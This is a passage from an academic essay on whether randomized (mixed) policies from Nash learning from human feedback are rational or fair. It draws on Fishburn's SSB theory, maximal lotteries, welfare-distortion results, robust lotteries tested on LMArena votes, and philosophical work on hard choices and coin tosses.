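Fishburn's theory replaces the utility of a lottery with a function φ(p, q), which measures how strongly the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q. Reversing the order changes the sign, so φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). The value of φ for two lotteries is the probability-weighted average of its values for all the pairs of outcomes they might produce. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). According to *SSB utility theory* (1984), the general theory keeps much of the structure of expected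 utility but drops the transitivity and independence axioms. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery not change which one the agent prefers.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) points out that, by the minimax theorem, there is always a lottery to which such an agent prefers no other. If φ equals the margins in the A, B and C cycle, that lottery again gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. The agent does not strictly prefer the lottery to A, B or C, because φ is zero in each comparison. But it would want to exchange A for C, and it would not want to exchange the lottery for anything. This is the best available argument that randomizing can be a rational response to a cycle.

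A problem still remains after the draw, because if the lottery yields C, the agent prefers B. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) finds the best choice by treating a whole plan as a single decision. The familiar method of working backwards through a decision tree one step at a time is available if the agent's preferences are transitive. An agent with cyclic preferences may therefore have to commit to the lottery's result in advance. Software can do this easily, but the user who receives C has not committed to accepting it.

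It is also unclear whose preferences these are. In the example, each of the 20 annotators had a consistent ranking, and only the majority preferences formed a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem that allows the group to be treated as one of Fishburn's agents. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries have the structure Fishburn described, and that some technical conditions hold. Only one way of combining these preferences then treats everyone alike, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives. The maximal lottery comes first in the resulting collective ranking. This is a reason for the group to choose the lottery, but not for a single person whose own ranking is consistent.

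An observer also can't always tell from the probabilities that an agent's preferences form a cycle. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves that some nontransitive preferences produce exactly the same choice probabilities as a consistent utility function combined with a penalty that depends on those probabilities. RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy has this second form, since it maximises a score minus that penalty.

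### Hedging between values

A mixed policy might instead hedge between values. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between an early flight, which guarantees he will arrive in time for a talk, and a later one, which gives him the morning with his family. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed representing such a conflict with several utility functions instead of just one.

Suppose there are two permissible utility functions:

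| | First function | Second function | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A cautious person might choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, a rule called maximin. If A has probability p, the first function gives the mixture a value of p and the second gives it 1 − p. The lower value is highest when p is 0.5, so an even mixture raises the worst case from 0 to 0.5.

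However, each function ranks another option above the mixture. The first assigns 1 to A, the second assigns 1 to B, and both assign 0.5 to the mixture. A rule that allowed only options that are best on at least one function would therefore exclude the mixture. Once the draw has produced A or B, the worst case is 0 again.

The calculation also assumes that one unit on the first function is worth as much as one unit on the second. Expected-utility theory gives no basis for this assumption, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If the second function gave B a value of 4 instead of 1, the maximin policy would choose A with probability 80%, because the expected values under the two functions, p and 4 × (1 − p), are equal when p = 0.8.

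Setting each function's worst option to 0 and its best to 1 would fix the scale, but then irrelevant options can change the mixture. Suppose we add an option D, which the first function values at 0 and the second at −3. After rescaling, the second function gives D a value of 0, A 0.75 and B 1. Maximin now chooses A with probability 80%, so adding D has changed the odds between A and B even though D is never chosen.

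Even with a common scale, this argument does not support the probabilities in an equilibrium policy. If 60% of permissible orderings rank A above B, the equilibrium policy always chooses A, but maximin still mixes evenly because it ignores how many orderings favour each option. The two policies also differ in the cycle with 20 annotators. If every ranking the annotators use scores its first option 1, its second 0.5 and its third 0, maximin chooses each response a third of the time, while the equilibrium policy chooses them 40%, 20% and 40% of the time. In general, maximin guards against applying the wrong values, while the equilibrium policy guards against losing to a rival's answer.

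*Multicriteria Efficiency with Arbitrary Finite Sets and Cyclic Preferences* (1988) shows that Fishburn's theory also applies to several criteria, even if the preferences on each form a cycle. There is always at least one lottery that no other lottery dominates, but this condition does not single out a mixture. In the example with A and B, both pure options and every mixture meet it.

### Two opaque boxes

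Theorists also disagree about how to compare lotteries over unranked options. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* discusses a puzzle by Caspar Hare. You rank neither a skiing holiday nor a beach holiday above the other, and an extra $20 would not settle the choice. Somebody tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes in which of two opaque boxes, then adds $20 to the larger box. You may take one box.

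| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | skiing + $20 | beach + $20 |
| Regular box | beach | skiing |

If you consider only the possible prizes and their probabilities, you should take the larger box, because both boxes offer an even chance of each holiday and the larger one adds $20. But whichever way the coin landed, you do not prefer the larger box's contents to the regular box's, so it is hard to see why you would be required to take the larger box.

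Four plausible principles conflict here:

1. If two options offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, you should be indifferent between them.
2. If one option gives you something you prefer in every state of the world, you should prefer that option.
3. If you prefer X to Y and are indifferent between Y and Z, you should prefer X to Z.
4. If there is no state in which you prefer Y's outcome to X's, you are not required to prefer Y to X.

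The first principle implies that you should be indifferent between the regular box and the larger box without the $20. The second implies that you should prefer the larger box with the $20 to the same box without it. The third then requires you to prefer the larger box with the $20 to the regular box, but the fourth implies that you are not required to.

Hare cautiously sides with the first principle, as do Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Miriam Schoenfield defends something like the fourth, as do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Doody thinks each camp has good reason to reject the other's principle, and so derives a second contradiction from weaker assumptions.

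In this version, you can pay $2.50 for the larger box with its $20, or you can roll a die. If it lands on 1, you get the regular box. Otherwise, you get the larger box with its $20 for free. Rolling never gets you something you like less than what you'd get by paying, and five times out of six it gets you something you like more. Surely you are not required to pay, but Doody shows that a few principles about dominance, transitivity and balancing gains against losses imply that you are. Doody thinks the most promising responses are to accept this result or give up transitivity.

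Fishburn shows by example that comparing options state by state can lead to a cycle. Four bets each pay $7,000, $8,000, $9,000 or $10,000 with equal probability, but in different states. The first pays $1,000 more than the second in three of the four states and $3,000 less in the other. The second compares with the third in the same way, the third with the fourth, and the fourth with the first. Someone who prefers whichever bet pays more in most states will have cyclic preferences, while someone who considers only the prizes and their probabilities will be indifferent.

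The same choice of method affects comparisons between policies. Suppose "go" and "stay" are unranked, and an old policy recommends each half the time. A new policy does the same but adds slightly better practical advice to both. NLHF draws the two policies' responses independently, so half the time they recommend the same course and the new policy wins. The rest of the time annotators split evenly, so the new policy's overall win rate is 75%. If the draws were linked like the boxes, so that the policies always recommended opposite courses, the new policy's win rate would be only 50%.

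In the simplest case, the two camps agree that an even lottery between "go" and "stay" is not better than "go" itself. One camp compares the options state by state. In each state the lottery gives either "go" or "stay", and "stay" is unranked against "go", so nothing requires you to prefer the lottery. The other camp considers probabilities and each permissible ordering. The lottery ranks above "go" on orderings that favour "stay", but below it on orderings that favour "go". By the same reasoning, neither camp makes the lottery better than "stay".

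## Is a mixed policy a fair compromise between people who disagree?

A lottery can fairly settle a disagreement between people, even if it may do nothing for one person who cannot rank two options. If two siblings both want the front seat, a coin toss gives each an equal chance. An equilibrium policy can also spread its probability over answers that different people prefer. But its probabilities come from win rates, so their fairness needs a separate argument. Supporters have offered three: the axioms that single out maximal lotteries, a guarantee about average welfare, and the claim that mixing preserves minority preferences.

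### The axioms

Maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, the requirements introduced earlier for merging groups of voters and adding variants of an option. Brandl and colleagues point out that these requirements stop whoever runs the vote from changing the result by splitting the electorate or entering the same proposal several times. They also proved that no rule can meet both requirements without using weighted lotteries.

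A second argument starts from Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. With three or more options, a method that always turns individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking must ignore some unanimous preference, let irrelevant options affect the comparison of two others, or make one person a dictator. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* avoids this result by allowing mixtures of options and collective preferences that run in a circle. Arrow's other conditions, together with equal treatment of voters, then single out maximal lotteries, as the previous section mentioned. The paper's example is a parliament of 100 delegates with four budget proposals:

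| Delegates | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rule gives C a two-thirds share, A and B one sixth each, and D nothing. Every delegate's vote counts equally, but the shares are not proportional to the number of supporters. C's share is four times A's, although C has 45 first choices and A has 25.

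The theorem also assumes that each delegate prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome when one outcome is drawn from each. A delegate who ranks the proposals A, B, C, D must then be indifferent between C for certain and an even chance of A or D. Someone who could live with A, B or C but thought D a disaster would prefer C, but the rule treats people equally by disregarding how much each of them has at stake.

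Neither set of axioms requires that a minority get a share. Random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite, treats voters alike and satisfies population-consistency. It also leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged when clones of an option are added. It fails only the part of composition-consistency that concerns how probability is divided among the clones.

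For example, suppose half the voters favour "stay" and half favour "go", and that "go" comes in two wordings. All the "go" voters prefer the first wording, but a third of the whole electorate, all of them "stay" voters, prefer the second. Random dictatorship gives the first wording 50% and the second nothing. Composition-consistency would require 33% and 17%, because if the two wordings were the only options, random dictatorship would choose the first two-thirds of the time. This fault is minor and hardly justifies denying a 49% minority any share of the answers.

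### Average welfare in the worst case

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved the welfare guarantee mentioned earlier, in which people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and a larger η makes their choices more reliable. If every utility lies between 0 and 1 and there is enough data, the best possible policy delivers at most

η × (exp(η) + 1) / (2 × (exp(η) − 1))

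times the average utility of the maximal lottery. If each person supplies only one comparison, no other rule can guarantee a lower ratio. The ratio is 1.08 when η is 1 and 2.53 when η is 5.

Some loss is unavoidable because choices reveal little about how much people care. Let η be 5, and suppose that 81% of people get a utility of 0.1 from "go" and 0 from "stay", while 19% get 0 from "go" and 1 from "stay". Members of the larger group choose "go" only 62% of the time because they barely care, and members of the smaller group choose "stay" 99% of the time. Overall, "go" wins 50.5% of the comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always recommends "go". Average utility is then 0.081, compared with 0.19 if it always recommended "stay".

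The standard method, RLHF, has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, RLHF's worst-case ratio is at least about η when η is large, which is twice NLHF's. With such a limit, RLHF's ratio can grow exponentially in η, while NLHF's bound stays the same. This is a good reason to prefer NLHF if engineers care about average utility and know nothing about who gave which answer.

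It is a weaker reason to call the policy fair. In the example, the policy sacrifices a large interest of the few to a small interest of the many, and it does not mix at all. An average also ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities instead would favor the first answer. One comparison per person cannot support such a rule, because the results are the same whether people are indifferent or evenly and bitterly divided. Two can be enough, under some assumptions about how utilities depend on an answer's features.

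### What happens to a minority

Liu and colleagues argue that a model that gives only one response can suppress minority preferences, especially when the prompt asks for an opinion. They estimate that NLHF's policy will usually mix responses, and for this reason they consider the mixing an advantage.

But when there is a Condorcet winner, the minority gets nothing, as in the earlier 51 to 49 split between "go" and "stay". Swamy and colleagues hoped that no significant part of the population would be consistently unhappy, but here almost half would be. Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend this by arguing that a Condorcet winner is a consensus choice that best reflects the population's interests. That is plausible for an answer that beats many rivals by wide margins, but 51% against a single rival is not a consensus.

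A mixed policy can still exclude a large minority's view, because it may mix only different wordings of the same recommendation. If 60% of people prefer every wording of "go" to "stay", and the other 40% prefer "stay", the policy gives "stay" no probability, however many wordings of "go" it mixes.

The best defence of majority rule is that the same people are not always in the minority. If every prompt divides people 60 to 40, and the camps form afresh each time, everyone gets the answer they prefer 60% of the time. A lottery matching the split would give them that answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Brandl and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and Gehrlein in which simple majority rule also gave higher expected satisfaction than proportional lotteries. But the defence fails for people who are repeatedly in the minority, as may happen to those who share a language,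 a religion or a political outlook.

### Groups that the overall vote hides

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, looked for such groups in votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Their lotteries choose among language models rather than answers, but the mathematics is the same. They grouped 37,109 votes on 23 models by the language of the prompt: 26,172 English, 4,842 Polish, 3,530 Russian and 2,565 Chinese.

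The maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall but left a significant gap for some languages. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn votes came from language groups with opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time, out of a possible 50%. These pairs had few votes, so some of the apparent reversals may be noise. The most divisive pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had 54 English comparisons, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese.

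Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries. Each group's weight starts at its share of the votes, but up to a fraction ρ of the total weight can move from some groups to others. The robust lottery is the one with the best worst-case win rate across these shifts. When ρ is 0, it is the maximal lottery. When ρ is 1, any one group can count as the whole population, and the robust lottery for LMArena divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

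On votes not used to compute the lotteries, raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-served group and modestly lowered it in the best-served groups. It also made the results more dependable. The maximal lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on these votes than on the votes used to compute it, while the most cautious robust lottery's was about 2 points lower. The pattern was similar in HUMAINE, a dataset that records voters' ethnic groups.

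Mixing can therefore help groups that the majority overrules, but here the maximal lottery did not mix. The robust lottery did, because the researchers had named the groups to protect and chosen how much weight could shift. It does not protect a minority that nobody has labelled in this way.

A system that can identify a user's group may not need a single lottery for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF's welfare guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. In their simplest example, half the users value only the first of two answers and the other half value only the second. Every fixed lottery gives an average utility of one half, while a policy that chooses the answer by user type can give everyone a utility of 1.

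Their method learns one policy that matches the best worst-case guarantee in every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, the best fixed lottery for that group would have given 28% more utility on average than NLHF did, but only 8% more than the new method. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than generating open-ended text, but the result shows how poorly a policy with only an average guarantee can serve a particular group.

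### Rules that give shares

The alternatives are easiest to compare when 60% of people firmly prefer "go", 40% firmly prefer "stay", and there are no other answers. In the table, there is no penalty, and the two camps are the groups for the robust lottery.

| Rule | Chance of "go" | Chance of "stay" | Average chance of getting one's preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy (maximal lottery) | 100% | 0% | 60% |
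| Reward training | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Calibrated ensemble, drawing one member | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Population-proportional rule | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Robust lottery, ρ = 0.2 | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| Robust lottery, ρ = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The robust lottery gives "stay" no probability until ρ exceeds 0.1, because "go" keeps its majority if no more than a tenth of the weight moves. A penalty would leave "stay" some probability under the first two rules, but the amount would depend on both the reference policy and the size of the minority.

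Random dictatorship gives each person the same chance of deciding the answer. It also gives nobody a reason to misreport their favourite, and Brandl and colleagues cite a proof that it is the only rule that does this and never chooses an option that everyone likes less than another. But every first choice gets a share, however few people hold it. If 1% of annotators favoured a dangerous answer, a model would give it in about 10,000 of every million conversations. The equilibrium policy would exclude it as long as majorities preferred the other answers. Random dictatorship also requires each person's favourite among all possible responses, and annotators never state this when they compare two responses at a time.

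In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Daniel Halpern and three coauthors use pairwise data to train several reward models instead of one, so that the fraction of models that score A above B matches the fraction of people who prefer A. In the 60 to 40 case, three out of five models would score "go" higher. One reward model per annotator would match the data perfectly, but engineers never see annotators' full preferences, and training that many models would be impractical. The paper proves that a small ensemble is enough. The number of models needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of annotators.

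A system can then draw one reward model for each conversation and give the answer that model ranks first. However, matching every pairwise split does not determine how often each answer comes first. If the data split evenly on every pair, an ensemble with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A matches them perfectly, and so does one with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B. But the first ensemble never outputs B, and the second never outputs A.

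Population-proportional methods try to give each answer the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data set an upper limit on that share. Anyone who ranks A first prefers A to every rival, so A's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest win rate. A simple rule is to make each probability proportional to this limit. In the earlier example with 20 annotators, after two of them had moved A into first place, the three approaches compare as follows:

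| | First choices | Proportional to lowest win rate | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 39% | 29% |
| B | 25% | 26% | 14% |
| C | 30% | 35% | 57% |

The simple rule follows support much more closely than the equilibrium does. (The game cannot be adjusted to do the same, since no smooth payoff makes the equilibrium match an arbitrary target.)

All these rules divide probability between the camps' answers, but a compromise ordinarily means an answer that both camps can accept. Reward training sometimes produces one. Suppose there are two more answers: "postpone", which suggests asking the employer for a later start date, and a vague answer that nobody likes much.

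| Ranking, best first | Share of people | 
|---|---|
| go, postpone, vague, stay | 60% |
| stay, postpone, vague, go | 40% |

"Go" wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. "Postpone" wins 40% against "go", 60% against "stay" and 100% against the vague answer, for an average of 67%. Reward training ranks answers by their average win rate, so it chooses "postpone", the second choice of both camps. The equilibrium policy still always recommends going. Random dictatorship never recommends postponing, and neither does the robust lottery when ρ is 1, because each camp prefers its own favourite to postponing.

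Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency of the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability. They also report the standard criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. In the example, the compromise wins only because the candidates happened to include a poor, vague answer. Without that answer, "postpone" averages only 50% and "go" wins again. Reward training therefore did not reach the compromise by weighing the two camps' interests.

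### Equal claims and fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond gave a well-known argument for lotteries in 1967. Suppose two people would benefit equally from a good that only one of them can have. Giving it to the first person produces the same total benefit as tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a chance.

John Broome explained this judgment in his 1990 paper *Fairness*. He defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to them, rather than because giving it to them would have good effects. He argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something indivisible, one must go without, but giving each an equal chance partly satisfies both claims. Broome also holds that other considerations, such as the total good a choice would do, can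 outweigh fairness.

Maximal lotteries do not guarantee a fair compromise. When two people want opposite things, the vote is tied and every lottery between the two options is maximal, including one that always selects the first person's preferred option. Brandl and colleagues note that no deterministic choice meets basic standards of fairness in an exact tie, but their rule permits a coin toss without requiring it.

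Equal claims do not determine the probabilities for larger groups either. In the 60 to 40 case, random dictatorship gives each person an equal chance of deciding, but members of the majority get the answer they want more often. An even lottery gives everyone the same chance of getting the answer they want, but satisfies fewer people on average. Choosing "go" satisfies the most people but gives the others no chance. Each of these methods could be defended as fair or as a reasonable departure from fairness. The equilibrium probabilities in a cycle generally match none of them, because they depend on the margins between rival answers. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the equal thirds give each person an equal chance of their favourite colour only because the example is symmetrical.

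It is also doubtful that annotators have claims of this kind. An annotator who judges that "go" is the better advice for someone with a sick father will not have to move abroad or stay at home. The annotator's choice is evidence about what would help the user, like a witness's testimony. A court should hear conflicting witnesses fairly, but it does not owe them proportional chances of deciding the verdict. If 40% of annotators have misread the answer, disregarding their choices wrongs nobody.

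Annotators have a stronger case when they stand in for people whom the model's behaviour affects. If a widely used model describes a dispute over abortion or immigration, people on each side may reasonably object if it always presents the other side's view. But they want a share of the model's answers across many conversations, and those answers can be divided between the two views. Brandl and colleagues observe that the probabilities in a lottery can also stand for shares of time or money, as in the parliament's budget. Giving one view a 40% chance in each of a million conversations comes close to actually dividing them, so fair shares matter more than a fair draw in any one conversation. The equilibrium policy does badly by this standard because it gives a 49% minority nothing.

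The user's position is different, because someone who asks whether to take the job abroad is the only person with a claim on that answer, so a lottery has no competing claims to settle fairly. Good advice is not scarce either, since giving it to one user does not take it away from another. If "stay" is the better advice for this user and the model draws "go", the user can fairly complain that the model could have given the better answer without depriving anyone else. This complaint stands even if the user had a good chance of getting the better answer, and even if the policy was fair to the annotators.

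Two users in the same situation might also receive opposite recommendations. Both had the same chance of getting each answer, so the policy did not favour either of them. If neither answer is better, neither user is clearly worse off. But a policy that gave both users the same answer would also have treated them equally, so equal treatment is not a reason to use a lottery.

Brandl and colleagues think a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election but could suit coworkers who decide every day where to have lunch. Because the draw is repeated, a coworker who dislikes today's restaurant will probably get a better one later in the week. A user deciding whether to leave a sick father may face that choice only once, so repetition does not help them much.

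Chance has a clearer role when users do compete for something. If a hundred people ask a model to recommend a flat and only one good flat is available, a random choice gives each person a fair chance. The probabilities should depend on the number of flats and the strength of each person's claim, but the annotators' comparisons include neither.

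## Is a coin toss a proper answer to a hard choice?

Someone who decides only for themselves, as the user with a sick father largely does, has no rival claims for a lottery to settle fairly. If tossing a coin makes sense in that case, it must be because of how the options compare or what the toss does for the person deciding.

### Picking, committing and drifting

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. People choose when a reason favours one option over the others, and pick when they take one without such a reason. A shopper buying one of several identical tins of soup can only pick.

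The political theorist Peter Stone separates lotteries, such as coin tosses, from other ways of selecting without reasons. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, mention one difference, which is that unconscious biases may influence a person who picks. A shopper choosing between tins may nearly always take the one on the right, for example, and tossing a fair coin removes that influence.

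Ruth Chang thinks picking is the right response only when the options are equally good. In *Hard Choices*, she matches each way in which two options can compare with a response of its own:

| How the options compare | Fitting response |
|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it |
| They are equally good | Pick either, by tossing a coin if you like |
| They are incomparable | Plump for one, which is not an exercise of reason |
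| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |

Sartre thought that no reasons or values existed before his student's decision, so the student could only plump for an option. Chang doubts that most hard choices are like this, because people seem to choose careers and places to live as rational agents.

Suppose a career in philosophy offers intellectual excitement, a career in law offers financial security, and the two are on a par. The reasons that the facts supply, which Chang calls "given" reasons, don't settle which to choose. But you can commit to intellectual excitement as something you stand for, as people commit to a spouse or a cause. On Chang's view, this commitment creates a new reason, and you may then have most reason overall to become a philosopher. Somebody else with the same given reasons may commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer. Tossing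 a coin cannot create such a reason, and Chang considers it irrational to choose between two such careers that way.

It is less clear that this rules out the coin. Chang also allows people to drift, for example into law because it is the safest path or pleases their parents, without standing behind either feature. Drifting is rational, she says, because the given reasons permit both careers. If so, they also permit whichever career the coin selects. Chang could reply that drifters still choose their option intentionally, but so does someone who tosses a coin and then enrols in law school. That person can also commit to the law after the toss. Chang's account gives a good reason to think a toss leaves out something valuable, but a weaker one to think it is a mistake.

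Commitment also has to come from the person whose life the choice is about. A model that randomly selects "go" has not committed the user to anything, and Chang thinks AI systems should leave genuine hard choices to a human.

Her view makes no exception for small matters, since two hairstyles or toaster ovens can also be on a par. Other philosophers think the answer depends on the stakes. Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, accepts random selection between Lisbon and Barcelona but not for Sartre's student. According to Reuter and Messerli, an important decision opens or closes many other possibilities, which makes it hard to correct. Someone disappointed by Lisbon can visit Barcelona next year, but the student could not get back the years he spent away from his mother.

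However, a choice can be important without being hard. Choosing between two equally good law firms may shape a whole career, even though no reason favours either firm. If people need to stand behind their important decisions, as Reuter and Messerli suggest, that need would also count against tossing a coin between the firms.

### What a toss can contribute

The main argument for tossing a coin is that when good reasons can't settle a choice, chance at least keeps bad ones from settling it. If "go" and "stay" are unranked, something other than the balance of reasons will determine which one the user picks. Without a toss, that might be which option the user heard about first, a dislike of paperwork, or a brother's nagging.

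An equilibrium policy doesn't automatically have this advantage, because its odds are not those of a fair coin. When annotators are evenly split, for example, it keeps the reference policy's probabilities, even if those only reflect which advice was common in the training text.

A coin toss can also stop people from finding good reasons they haven't noticed yet. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* reports that a coin flip reduces people's need for information when they make a decision. This helps someone who has already thought enough, but harms someone who hasn't noticed that they could take a cheap flight home every month.

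Chislenko raised a different objection in 2016. Before tossing a coin, you have to select one and decide which side stands for which option. You cannot make all of these decisions by further tosses, because you would never finish. If you can make them in some other way, why not make the original choice that way too? One answer is that bias in these preliminary steps does no harm. A fair coin gives "go" an even chance however you assign the sides, whereas the same bias applied directly to the choice would decide it.

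Another answer, from Shao (2025) in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, is that a toss can reduce regret. People regret outcomes more when they feel responsible for them, and they tend to attribute the result of a toss to luck. A toss also makes it less obvious that another decision would have turned out better. If you choose between two lottery tickets and pick the losing one, you know the other would have won. If a coin picked the losing ticket, you can only think that you might have taken the other one without the coin.

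Shao works this out for a diner who remembers two restaurants, A and B, but not which was the good one. A meal at the good one is worth 10 units and a meal at the other 5. If each is equally likely to be the good one, then A, B and a coin toss are all worth 7.5 units before counting regret. If the toss would cause less regret, it is the best option.

Now suppose the diner is 51% confident that A is the good restaurant. Before regret, the values are

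- A: 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 5 = 7.55
- B: 0.49 × 10 + 0.51 × 5 = 7.45
- a coin toss: (7.55 + 7.45) / 2 = 7.5

Tossing a coin is still better than going straight to A if it reduces expected regret by more than 0.05 units. Shao is more tentative about this second case, because a diner who goes to A has done the best they could and may have nothing to regret.

Both cases involve uncertainty, because one restaurant is better and the diner doesn't know which. Regret, as Shao defines it, comes from realising that a different decision would have led to a better outcome. If "go" and "stay" are truly unranked, the user has no better option to discover. People may well feel regret anyway, so the coin might still comfort them. But they would have to know about the toss, and a user who receives one answer from a mixed policy doesn't know that the model drew it at random.

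### Tosses that add up badly

Choosing at random between unranked options can lead to a clearly worse result when the choices come in a sequence. Take a traveller who cannot rank Lisbon and Barcelona, even if one comes with up to $30 more than the other. The traveller has a voucher for Lisbon and $30 in cash. Three times in a row, a travel agent will offer to swap the traveller's current voucher for one to the other city for $10. The traveller knows this in advance and tosses a coin to decide each time.

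| Exchanges accepted | Final result | Probability | Better result that was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lisbon and $30 | 1/8 | None |
| 1 | Barcelona and $20 | 3/8 | None |
| 2 | Lisbon and $10 | 3/8 | Lisbon and $30 |
| 3 | Barcelona and no cash | 1/8 | Barcelona and $20 |

Half the time, the traveller ends up with less money and the same holiday they could have had anyway, even though no toss selected an option worse than the alternative on offer. With ten offers (and enough cash to pay for them), the probability of such a loss would be about 99%.

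This problem isn't unique to the coin. Anyone who treats each selection as a fresh start can make the same exchanges by picking. Commitment in Chang's sense doesn't prevent these exchanges either, because she holds that a commitment does not bind you later and you can undo it a moment after making it.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* traces the difficulty to a conflict between three principles:

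1. It is less rational to make a series of choices that you know will end in a worse result than another available series than to make a series with no such defect.
2. If one series is more rational than another, the difference must come from the rationality of the individual choices in it.
3. If only the value of the options matters, one option is more rational than another only if the options now available differ in a way that favours it.

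The choices of two travellers show the conflict. The first gave up Lisbon with $30 for Barcelona with $20, and can now exchange it for Lisbon with $10. By the first two principles, this traveller does better to keep Barcelona. The second turned down Barcelona with $30, holds Lisbon with $10, and can now exchange it for Barcelona with $20. By the same two principles, this traveller does better to keep Lisbon. But both are choosing between Barcelona with $20 and Lisbon with $10, so by the third principle, either the same option should be favoured in both cases or no option should be favoured in either.

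One way to avoid the problem is to give up the second principle and judge a series of exchanges as a whole. Each exchange may then be rational even though the series is not, which leaves the traveller without clear guidance when deciding. If the judgment of the series is to guide each decision, options that are no longer available must matter, which means giving up the third principle too.

Perhaps the most natural response is to give up the third principle directly, since the mistake seems to be accepting something worse than what you just turned down. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* objects that this is the sunk cost fallacy. Money already spent on half a canal is no reason to finish it, and a lost chance of Lisbon with $30 is likewise no reason to refuse something worse now.

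The paper therefore gives up the first principle. It compares the traveller at successive moments to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for them and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On this view, the traveller who loses $20 for nothing is no less rational than the one who keeps the first voucher. That is hard to accept when the traveller is a single person who knows all three offers are coming, because she can decide to exchange at most once, while the two players can't control each other's moves.

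According to the paper, the traveller may use past options as a tie-breaker, though reason doesn't require it. So the traveller can permissibly toss a coin without loss by tossing once between two whole plans (keeping Lisbon with $30, or exchanging once for Barcelona with $20) and then sticking to the result.

According to Reuter and Messerli, the philosopher Martin Peterson draws the opposite lesson from such sequences and recommends randomizing as protection. In Peterson's example, a person exchanges x+ for y, then y for x, and then pays a little to get x+ back. Someone who always accepts the exchanges repeats this cycle forever, while someone who decides randomly is supposed to escape it. But if the exploiter repeats each offer until the person accepts, tossing a fair coin only slows the loss. Each of the two unranked exchanges takes two offers on average, so the person pays once in every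 five offers instead of once in every three.

A user can run into the same trouble by asking a model for advice more than once. Suppose the model recommends going in half its answers and staying in the other half, and the user asks in three separate conversations. All three answers will agree only a quarter of the time. A user who is told to go might give up their flat, then ask again, be told to stay, and turn down the job. They would end up with neither the flat nor the job, which is worse than staying from the start. A model that always gave the same answer, or remembered and repeated its first one, would not cause this.

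### Do people reject the coin?

Peter Schaber wrote in 1994 that we would toss a coin without hesitation between two equally valuable options, but consider it inappropriate when the options are only roughly equal. Reuter and Messerli tested this by asking 146 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank. The participants then imagined a 5% discount on one of the two. If the discount made that option better than the other, Reuter and Messerli inferred that the participant had found the original options equally good. If neither option was better after the discount, they counted the choice as hard. They then asked whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to decide between the original options. The table shows how many said yes.

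| | Options equally good | Hard choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 of 33 | 11 of 21 |
| Events | 18 of 24 | 11 of 14 |
| Courses of study | 14 of 25 | 15 of 29 |
| All three | 53 of 82 (65%) | 37 of 64 (58%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, regardless of the order of the questions. Most people with a hard choice accepted the coin toss, contrary to what Schaber expected. But the groups were small, and the totals don't rule out acceptance being more than 20 percentage points lower in hard choices.

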